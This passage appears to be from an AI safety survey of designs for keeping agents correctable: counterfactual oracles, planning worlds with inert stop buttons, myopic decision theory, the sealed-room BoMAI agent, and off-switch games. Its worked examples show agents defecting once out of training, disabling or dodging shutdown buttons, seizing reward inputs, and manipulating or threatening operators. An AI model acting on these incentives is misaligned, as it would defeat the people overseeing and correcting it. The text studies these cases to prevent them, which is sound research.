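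A counterfactual oracle also avoids self-fulfilling prophecies. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people did. For a company that would earn 6 with no forecast, an oracle optimized to be right after publication would forecast 10.5, and its forecast would come true, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, the profit the company would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

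The drawback is that the published forecast is wrong. When people read the forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8. In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. For some questions, though, people want to know what would happen if no one read the forecast. For example, an oracle that forecasts flood deaths should predict how many people would die without the warning.

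The oracle is useful only for questions whose answers the automatic system can mark. Asking whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer has been erased. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in 1,000 questions, it needs about a million questions to get a thousand marked answers. Users also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

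Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a variant that never erases the oracle's answers. The oracle predicts what would happen if people saw a blank screen, but people always see its answer, so the situation it has to predict never appears in its data. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would.

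### Planning in a world without the button

Holtman's oracle is one application of a general method. The agent learns as accurate a model of the world as it can, makes a deliberately altered copy of the model, works out the best action in that copy, and performs that action in the real world. Holtman calls the altered copy the planning world.

For a stop button, the designer alters the copy so that pressing the button has no effect. The agent may predict that somebody will press the button, but in the planning world the agent keeps working afterwards, so it has no direct reason to prevent the press. Holtman gives the agent two more stopping rules and also removes them from the planning world. One stops the agent after a fixed time, in case its supervisors can't. The other stops it if its expected score exceeds a limit, which might mean that it had suddenly become much more powerful.

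The method can also protect a terminal through which people correct the agent's goal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each paperclip and can make 10 per step. If it takes the terminal's real effects into account when planning, it will do far better by typing in a new goal that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step, and even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would justify starting one. Holtman's agent scores its whole planned future by its current goal, so typing in a new one would only waste a step. But the agent also can't prepare for a change of goal. If its owners announce they will want staples tomorrow, it may still turn all the wire into paperclips today.

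The agent still has some reasons to interfere with its stop button, because the people in the planning world behave like real people. An agent that wanted more paperclips might consider threatening everybody who refused to help make them. It would predict that threats work better if nobody can reach the button, so it might block access first. This could happen even though the button has no effect in the planning world, because people there still believe that it works.

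Holtman suggests further alterations to the planning world that might help. A designer could give the people in it powerful weapons that real people lack, which would make the agent less willing to start a fight. Or the designer could delete real weapons from it, so that people would have an advantage the agent hadn't planned for. But these alterations can interact badly with others. Holtman warns that imaginary weapons might make the agent with the goal terminal more dangerous, because the people in its planning world don't have a working terminal and may attack the agent instead.

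### Agents that assume they can't affect anyone

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger went further in 2021 with "lonely causal decision theory", described in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. An LCDT agent does the same, but first deletes from its model every effect of its choice on other agents' decisions or its own later ones. It makes these deletions only when it decides, so it can still learn how people respond to it.

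The aim is to prevent deception. Shimi and Hubinger consider an agent that can't tell whether it is still in training. If it defects in training, an overseer catches it, and it earns 1 and stops. If it defects after deployment, it earns 4. Cooperating takes it to the next stage, and cooperating at the last stage earns nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability $d$ earns on average

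$$d + 4d(1-d)$$

This is highest when $d$ is 5/8. An agent following the best overall policy therefore gets through training undetected three times in eight, and may then defect with nobody watching. A lonely agent assumes that its choice makes no difference to the overseer. It sees nothing at stake in training and a gain of 4 after deployment, so it always defects, and the overseer catches it immediately. Hubinger explained in the comments on the proposal that the theory is meant to ensure that an agent which will misbehave later also misbehaves in training, where its designers can correct it. It isn't meant to make the agent good.

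Such an agent can do little that depends on how people respond. It wouldn't ask somebody to open a door, because it assumes that asking has no effect. If a human judge decides its reward, it considers all its actions equally good. It can make long plans only if they don't require another agent to respond and it expects its later self to continue them. Shimi and Hubinger would mainly use it to imitate some trusted reasoning process, which requires matching what that process would do without influencing it.

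The deletions can also leave the agent with contradictory beliefs about the world. One commenter described an agent that burns a man's kite. The agent can't let this change its prediction of what he will do next, so it may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that he is still flying it. Holtman replied that in such a model the man would go through the motions of flying an invisible kite. Hubinger accepted the contradiction, arguing that it appears only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't damage what the agent has learned.

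The theory also needs a reliable way to identify agents. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells and doesn't mark any part as an agent, the deletions don't happen and the agent can still plan to manipulate that person. This is the problem of substitute hypotheses again, because an agent that can't consider its influence on people may still learn that certain sounds have useful effects on certain biological networks.

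### What an agent disregards, it doesn't protect

All these designs remove the agent's reason to attack something by making that thing irrelevant to its plans. The agent then has no reason to protect it either. Suppose the stop-button robot plans as if the button did nothing, and finds a shortcut that is worth an extra 0.1 but requires cutting the button's wire. The robot cuts the wire because it expects 10.1 with the shortcut and 10 without it. The button then doesn't work when the operator presses it, which happens three times in ten.

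An ordinary robot would give up 1 to disable the button. This one would give up nothing either to disable the button or to keep it working, so any small advantage can decide whether it disables the button. Suppose one of the robot's 20 routes damages the wire, and each route is equally likely to be the quickest for a given task. The robot then has a 99.4% chance of damaging the wire within 100 tasks.

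The same thing can happen to an oracle's readers. An answer that scored 5.1 when erased would beat the honest answer's 5, even if it started a panic whenever people read it. A commenter on Shimi and Hubinger's proposal pointed out that a lonely agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same either way. More generally, it would accept any harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

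Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a matching result about agents that can modify themselves. An agent they call "ignorant" evaluates its actions by assuming that its current policy will choose all its future actions. It therefore assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself. This means it may or may not modify itself at any moment, and the result can be arbitrarily bad.

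A hypothetical rover can collect one rock a day for 100 days by either of two routes, but one of them wrecks its computer on the first day. An ignorant rover values both routes at 100, so it takes the destructive one if that route offers an extra 0.1. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose by the ignorant rule.

They also analyse a "realistic" agent, which considers how each modification would change its later choices and judges the results by its present goals. They prove that it makes only harmless modifications. But the same foresight gives it a reason to stop its designers from correcting its goals, because a version of it with different goals would do worse by its present ones.

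One repair, proposed by Holtman, is to put sensors around the agent's computer and impose a penalty for anything that enters the area. If $B$ is the most that tampering could ever gain and the penalty is $200B$, even a plan with a 99% chance of fooling the sensors has an expected value of at most $0.99B - 0.01 \times 200B = -1.01B$. For the stop-button robot, a penalty of 1 for touching the wire would easily outweigh the gain from the shortcut. But the designer has to think of everything the button needs, including the receiver and the operator's path to the button. Very large penalties may also lead the agent to build defences around the protected area that endanger bystanders.

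Holtman also suggests making it unnecessary for the agent to damage its goal terminal. An agent that ignores the terminal's signal may still break up the terminal for scrap metal, so its owners should put the terminal far from the factory and keep a cheaper supply of scrap nearby. This helps with the dangers the owners foresee.

Helpers that the robot builds are harder to deal with. Soares and colleagues recognised in 2015 that an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid building other agents that resist shutdown. If the robot builds an assistant, giving it a stop button adds nothing to the robot's planned score, so the robot will probably leave the button out. Holtman's limit on expected score may stop the robot before it finishes the assistant. But if the two exceed the limit only after the assistant has started, the limit stops the robot and not the assistant. Holtman describes the general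 problem as unsolved.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers giving the AI an interest in shutting down properly. The AI would have one goal for worlds where nobody has pressed a shutdown button and another, to suspend itself, for worlds where somebody has. It should then keep its shutdown code, write that code if it were missing, and include it in any helpers it builds. But the AI would also have a stake in whether anybody presses the button, and may try to cause or prevent the press depending on which goal is easier to satisfy.

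*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two parts, one that plans as if somebody will press the shutdown button and one that plans as if nobody will. The first part's goal is to shut down, so it should object to cutting the button's wire. Neither part gains by changing whether somebody presses the button. The proposal handles other kinds of instruction by adding a part for every possible sequence of instructions, so one yes-or-no instruction a day for ten days would require 1,024 parts.

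## A proof that a memory penalty can keep the outside world out of an agent's model

An indifferent agent still knows about the influence it disregards, and could use that knowledge if its goal changed. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) to keep out of its model the dangerous belief that events in the outside world could raise its reward. They proved that BoMAI eventually stops holding this belief. They refined the design and the proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

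The design addresses a problem with AIXI. Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses, and because this is true, the evidence will favour it. AIXI then has a reason to seize the keyboard. If it earns 0.6 per step through honest work, it will earn 600,000 over a million steps. If it instead uses 1,000 of those steps to take control and then collects the maximum of 1 per step, it will earn 999,000, as long as nobody can take the keyboard back. If the hypothesis were deleted, AIXI would look for a substitute, since every reward it received would be evidence about the keys. Cohen and colleagues instead changed the agent's surroundings so that a safe hypothesis would be true.

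### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn 0. The next episode begins when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

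BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the rewards for the episode are fixed, so persuading the operator to seize a power station, for example, would gain BoMAI nothing.

The room has to stop information from leaking out during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two layers of concrete, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the layers. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If either vacuum fails, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

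BoMAI also has to learn how to earn reward, and trying things at random could be dangerous. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, therefore chooses its actions. The probability of this is

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the amount BoMAI expects to learn from the episode, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. The amount learned is the KL divergence between BoMAI's weights after the episode and before it.

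### The stored reward

The room makes outside events irrelevant to the reward the operator enters, but BoMAI might believe that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into getting someone to alter that number once the operator has left the room. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the typed and stored numbers have always matched. BoMAI therefore can't tell from experience which one is the reward, though it would behave very differently under each hypothesis.

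The hypothesis about the stored number has some basis, because a computer does read its past rewards from memory. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the computer. Their proof is about whether BoMAI has a reason to arrange tampering, and doesn't cover what it would learn if tampering succeeded.

### Charging for memory

Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI's hypotheses world-models. Each one is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine predicts observations and rewards using at most $\ell$ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output predictions.

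A model in which the operator's later actions change this episode's reward must work out those actions before it outputs the reward, which means fitting part of the outside world into its limited memory. A model that uses the typed number can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world. BoMAI can therefore still learn much about the outside world, such as how a cancer drug affects patients. The design aims to exclude only models in which the outside world responds to BoMAI in time to affect its current reward.

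The prior favours models that need little memory during an episode. In the 2021 version, a model's weight is

$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states the machine has, $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ is a harsher penalty. With $\beta = 1/2$, ten extra cells make a model about 1,000 times less likely at the start, and with $\beta = 1/100$ they make it $10^{20}$ times less likely.

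A low prior weight usually only delays a hypothesis's influence, because evidence can raise the weight. But if two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI actually does, no evidence changes their relative weights, so the smaller model always remains more probable. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so the larger one has no effect on its decisions.

This works only if models can't avoid the penalty. The first version of the design, which Cohen presented in the 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, penalised computing time instead of memory. Christiano pointed out in the comments that a program could calculate its answers in advance, without penalty, and store them in a table. By his estimate, the penalty would make no difference until after an extremely large number of episodes. Cohen changed the prior in response and later replaced it with the memory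 penalty. The penalty in the 2019 paper still counted only tape cells, although a machine can also store information in its internal states. The $\log_2 S$ in the newer formula accounts for these states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell.

### Benign models

Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause outside the room. This is hard to make exact because the parts of a Turing machine aren't labeled "operator" or "outside", so their definition compares the model's output with the real world. Let $F$ be a real-world quantity between 0 and 1 that has a value at least once between any two of BoMAI's actions. A model *models* $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions, its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as $F$. The model is benign if it models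 an $F$ whose values in each episode aren't caused by events outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused.

"The number the operator typed" is such a quantity, but "the number in the computer's memory next week" isn't, because BoMAI might persuade the operator to change it. The definition is enough for a proof, but it doesn't give designers a way to tell by inspection whether a particular machine is benign.

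The safety proof rests on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate model. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode onwards if its probabilities for BoMAI's whole future, given how BoMAI actually behaves, are never off by more than $\varepsilon$. The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate but not benign uses more memory than $\mu$. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that

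$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

They also prove a guarantee about performance. Write $V^{B}_i$ for BoMAI's expected reward in episode $i$ and $V^{h}_i$ for what the mentor would earn. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i \to \infty}\,\big(V^{B}_i - V^{h}_i\big) \ge 0$$

For any given margin, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. It also calls on the mentor less and less. Roughly speaking, the probability that it does so in episode $i$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. A probability of exactly $1/\sqrt{i}$ would mean about 2,000 calls in the first million episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become far better than any human, but they don't prove this.

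### How the proofs work

The performance proof assumes that BoMAI's hypothesis space contains the truth. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and eventually it learns little more from the mentor's episodes. By then its model accurately predicts the results of its own plans and the mentor's. BoMAI picks the plan that looks best, so its plan must be at least about as good as the mentor's.

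The safety proof also relies on the most probable model eventually becoming $\varepsilon$-accurate, which happens with probability 1. The memory penalty then deals with the accurate models that aren't benign. The proof treats all the models that use more memory than $\mu$ as a single rival with their combined prior weight. Because $\mu$ is the true model, the probability that the rival infinitely often assigns the observed history at least $c$ times the probability $\mu$ does is at most $1/c$. So if $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the rival's weight, the probability that BoMAI chooses an oversized model infinitely often is below $1/c$. The designer can make $c$ as large as they like by lowering $\beta$.

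Suppose BoMAI infinitely often chose models that aren't benign. After some episode those models would all be accurate, so by the Space Requirements Assumption they would need more memory than $\mu$. But with probability close to 1, BoMAI eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than $\mu$.

### Whether modelling the outside takes more memory

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. Tasks with two to four variables needed widths of 8 to 24, and tasks with 24 variables needed 400 or more.

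This is weak evidence. Two walking tasks, each with 24 variables, needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. People had entered these networks to get high scores, without trying to make them as small as possible. Several of the networks also choose actions without predicting what the environment will do. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

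There are reasons independent of these data to doubt the assumption. A single set of physical laws for the whole world might take a shorter program than the same laws plus a rule that they stop applying at the door. AIXI's prior favors short programs, so it could favor the model with no boundary. The memory penalty counts against that model, which has to keep track of the outside world during the episode.

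But the extra memory might be small. An accurate model of the room has to include the operator, whose brain contains a lot of information about the outside world. David Krueger won $20 from Cohen for pointing out, about the first version, that a model might reuse its simulation of a person's thoughts to simulate future events. A model could also use its unlimited memory between episodes to work out which messages would lead to tampering, and carry only a short list of them into the next episode. The assumption requires such a model to use more memory than $\mu$ but doesn't specify how much more, so the penalty may have to be very harsh.

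### The price of a harsh penalty

The proof gives a rough idea of how harsh. In a simple form of the 2019 prior, a model's weight is $p\,\beta^{\ell}$, where $p$ is the weight of its program. All the models with more cells than $\mu$ then have a combined weight of at most $\beta^{\ell+1}/(1-\beta)$, so $\mu$'s advantage over them is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\beta)}{\beta}$$

To keep the probability of failure below 1%, this has to exceed 100. If the program for $\mu$ has a weight of one in a million, $\beta$ has to be below about one in 100 million. A weaker penalty might also work, but this proof wouldn't cover it. The designer also doesn't know $p$, because that would require knowing the true model.

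With $\beta$ at one in 100 million, each extra cell penalizes a model by about 27 bits. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one whose predictions are one bit worse per episode. The true model overtakes the crude one after about 27,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 if $\beta$ were 1/2. Until then, BoMAI plans with the crude model, and the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't cover crude models. A harsher penalty therefore makes BoMAI more likely to be safe eventually, but it can lengthen the period before the guarantee applies.

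It also weakens the theorem that puts an upper bound on how often BoMAI needs its mentor, because that bound is inversely proportional to the true model's prior weight. If the true model uses 1,000 cells, the bound is over $10^{8000}$ for any ordinary value of $\eta$. BoMAI may need far less help than that, but the theorem doesn't show it.

BoMAI is also slow, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, a theoretical method for playing board games perfectly that came long before practical game-playing programs.

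### Before the guarantee applies

The theorem allows BoMAI to use dangerous models in any finite number of episodes, and one might be enough for a disaster. In a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano argued that eventual safety is easier to prove than it sounds. If BoMAI acts on a false belief that tampering will increase its reward, the belief makes a wrong prediction and loses weight. So even without a memory penalty, BoMAI can make this mistake only finitely often, provided that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. He thought Cohen really wanted a stronger result than the theorem established. Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous plans and learning that they fail.

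Cohen also considered having the mentor control all the early episodes. This helps only partly, because BoMAI can't test its predictions about its own behaviour while the mentor chooses its actions. The longer the mentor stays in charge, the later those predictions become accurate.

The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a version of the malign prior argument, in which the inhabitants of a simulated universe use one false prediction to make BoMAI print something harmful. Their program would lose its weight afterwards, but the harmful output would already have been printed. The memory penalty doesn't obviously prevent this, since the inhabitants could do most of their thinking between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized.

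Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason to expect BoMAI to be safe from the beginning. The mentor can easily teach it that it gets no reward after the door opens. BoMAI should learn this simple fact well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing little about the world, but less so for one already trained on a large part of the internet.

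### The operator

Even with a benign model, BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator in the room. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI would still answer no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the remaining steps would earn 0. Giving a single reward that ends the episode would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

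BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Dai worried more about an operator who leaves with harmful and very persuasive ideas. BoMAI wouldn't be trying to spread these ideas or to stop them from spreading.

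The 2021 paper describes a variant of BoMAI meant to be informative. At the end of each episode, the operator estimates the probability of some event, and BoMAI's score depends on the estimate's accuracy. If the event happens, an estimate of 80% scores −0.22 and one of 50% scores −0.69. This could give BoMAI an incentive to make events happen, so it predicts the log of results as a sequence that doesn't depend on its actions. The form of its hypotheses therefore rules out any effect of its actions on the results. That assumption may be false, because an operator who has left the room can cause some of the events.

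### If the room leaks

One commenter on Cohen's post asked whether the room has to work, or whether BoMAI only has to believe that it does. The proof requires a working room, because if BoMAI's actions could affect its current reward through the outside world, the perfectly accurate model $\mu$ would not be benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption would fail.

BoMAI would also probably discover the leak. Suppose that in one episode in 1,000, a message gets out and an accomplice changes the reward before the episode ends. Each time, a model that predicts these events gains about 10 bits over one that treats them as random. If the model needs 1,000 extra cells, at a penalty of 27 bits each, it makes up for the penalty after about 2,700 leaks, or 2.7 million episodes. If the room did not leak, the model would never gain those bits.

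## Simulated robots whose hypotheses omit the true human goal

Cohen and colleagues tried to keep BoMAI from believing that it could raise its reward through the outside world, which would hide a possible course of action from the agent. A hypothesis space can also omit what people truly want. Researchers have studied this omission in simulations and on real robot arms, mostly as a design fault, and it often makes a robot worse at accepting correction.

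### Why a robot might let itself be switched off

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Let $U$ be the plan's value to the person, and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot's gain from asking is

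$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The robot gains 8 by asking because it learns from Alice's answer whether the hotel is a good idea.

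The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, the robot expects 40 from booking and 40.5 from asking. Neth calculates that it will book without asking if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer is misleading. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people's choices are only partly rational, a robot that estimates their preferences from data must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone.

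Designers can't just make the robot more uncertain, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more plans to choose from.

### A confident mistake

Suppose that Alice wants to save money, but the robot can only consider that she wants comfort or wants to be near her meetings. The robot has records of ten trips, and on each she chose the cheaper of two hotels. That hotel was always the less comfortable one, and it was nearer her meetings on eight trips. The robot expects her to choose against her own wishes 5% of the time.

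Each of those eight trips favours nearness over comfort by 19 to one, and the other two favour neither, so the robot favours nearness by about 17 billion to one. Berk's theorem predicts this result, because nearness is the closest to the truth of the hypotheses the robot has left. If the robot had also had the true hypothesis, it would have favoured that over nearness by 361 to one.

An expensive hotel next door to Alice's meeting now has a free room. The robot thinks booking it is worth 40 to her, although it is really worth −40. The robot expects only 38 from asking first, because there is a 5% chance that she would refuse by mistake, so it books the room. Asking might not have helped, because if the hotel is also comfortable, both of the robot's hypotheses imply that she should want it, and the robot would treat a refusal as a mistake. If the missing hypothesis were restored with equal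 prior weight, the robot would be 99.7% sure that she wanted to save money, so it wouldn't book.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, for a robot certain of a single goal, asking is the best choice only if the robot expects the person never to make a mistake by that goal's standards. The robot can follow this reasoning perfectly even if it is wrong about the goal.

### A reversed sign

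Being uncertain doesn't help if all the robot's hypotheses share the same mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. The right choice depends on a fact about the person's values, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows it and the robot doesn't. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function:

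| Person's values | True value of risky plan | Value according to faulty robot | Value of safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot is as uncertain about the person's values as a working one, but it rates the risky plan higher in both cases, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and the person's values are 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other games can add to it, so no way of giving orders has a positive expected value.

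A stop button doesn't solve this if the robot treats a press as advice, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. If the designer hard-codes the robot to stop, the person can order the safe plan and press the button if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it will take that route and again cause the loss of 50.

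Carey therefore wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, separately checked module that works even when the robot's prior and reward function are wrong. He calls proofs about uncertain robots "no substitute for a working shutdown button". His 10% error rate is invented, so the example doesn't show how often robots would fail this way, but it does show that a robot can be uncertain about the human's goal and still rule out the true one.

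### Too few features and too many

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. In each round there are ten possible actions, and each action has a random score on each of ten features. The person gives every feature a weight, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its scores. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake:

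$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{\,\text{value}(a)/2}$$

If one action is worth two points more than another, the person is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to order it. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if the person has just ordered a different one.

Milli and colleagues measured obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the order. They also measured how much more reward the robot earned than it would have by always obeying. A robot can earn this extra reward only by disobeying some orders. With the correct features, the simulated robot became less obedient as it learned, and eventually followed only the orders that were best for the person.

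Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than with the correct ones and still eventually earned as much as possible. With too few features, it was less obedient than it should have been, and it could earn less than a robot that obeyed every order. They conclude that designers should err towards giving robots too many features.

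A missing feature can cause a robot to disobey. Suppose three routes score −1, 0 and 1 on speed, and the same on smoothness. No weighting of these features makes the middle route the single best. If a person orders the robot to take the middle route because the other two pass a sleeping child, a robot that considers only speed and smoothness will treat the order as a mistake.

This suggests a test for missing features. The simulated robot uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable. Almost any single order is the best action under some set of weights, so a robot with the right features should nearly always agree with an order if it has seen no others. In the test, the robot obeys every order for ten rounds and checks how often it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If that rate is too low, it keeps obeying permanently. Robots with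 missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did no worse.

Carey objects that the test can miss other gaps. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person choose this action every time, predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test. It then starts acting for itself and always performs the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore the off switch without detecting any disagreement.

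The simulation is also very simple, with random features and no irreversible actions, so it is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

### Noticing that nothing fits

The robot that misread Alice compared its hypotheses only with each other. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot also estimate how well each hypothesis explained a person's behavior. They call this estimate situational confidence. If it is low for every hypothesis, the robot probably lacks the one it needs.

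They tested the idea on a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup while people pushed it to correct its path. The robot works out how a push changes the features it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table, and then finds the smallest push that would have made the same change. Its confidence is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

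where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose a push of 4 would have been enough. If the person used 4.1, confidence is about 11 times higher than if they used 5. A lot of wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot converts its confidence into a probability that it has understood the correction, and learns less when that probability is low.

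Twelve people each did four tasks with this robot and with an ordinary one that learned fully from every push. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot's hypotheses included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other.

When the robot knew about the feature, the two methods did about equally well. When it didn't, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people had asked for. The ordinary robot treated attempts to straighten the cup as instructions about its height, and its path became unsteady. The robot that estimated its confidence avoided learning something false, but it still didn't know what people wanted. Participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't find that it understood them better or completed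 the tasks better.

Another experiment by Bobu and colleagues showed that a robot can confidently infer the wrong goal when the true one is missing from its hypotheses, which is a risk of deliberate exclusion. They asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some people's movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, a goal the robot could represent, and it became confident that they wanted to protect the laptop. The error could not be detected from the robot's confidence. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in richer hypothesis spaces, where some hypothesis will usually fit a few examples. The robot would then need many varied examples to show that the true goal was missing.

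The robot's response to low confidence also matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification, or discard the correction and carry on with its task. Discarding a push meant to adjust a cup may be harmless, but a robot that discarded a command to stop because it couldn't identify the reason would be more dangerous than one that learned the wrong lesson from the command.

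### Letting robots add goals

Recent work mostly tries to fill such gaps. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that detects which features its demonstrations have covered poorly, describes them in words and asks for demonstrations of them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, it recovered people's goals significantly better than a robot that asked at random. However, it asks about features it already has.

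A person can add a new feature using an earlier method described in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), which involves moving the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to one side of it. *Environment Edits* extends this method by having the person move an object while the robot's path stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

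Other researchers start with far more goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas most earlier work on such assistants allowed only a few. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a robot arm helps a person steering it with a joystick. The robot considers a short, changing list of goals, such as "open the oven", and can only help if the right one is on the list. The person can override the robot's help, which limits the harm when the right goal is missing.

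### Hiding options and hiding wants

None of these researchers omitted a human goal as a safety measure, so their results can't show how well a carefully chosen exclusion would work. But Bayes' rule gives the same result whether a hypothesis is missing by accident or by design, so a designer who removes a person's real goal should expect the robot to make the same confident mistakes.

The effect of restricting a robot's hypotheses depends on which hypotheses are excluded. The stop-button robot has one less reason to resist people if it doesn't know that its button works. But if the hotel-booking robot doesn't know that Alice might want to save money, it loses a reason to listen to her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists ignorance of shutdown and uncertainty about people's values as separate ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown.

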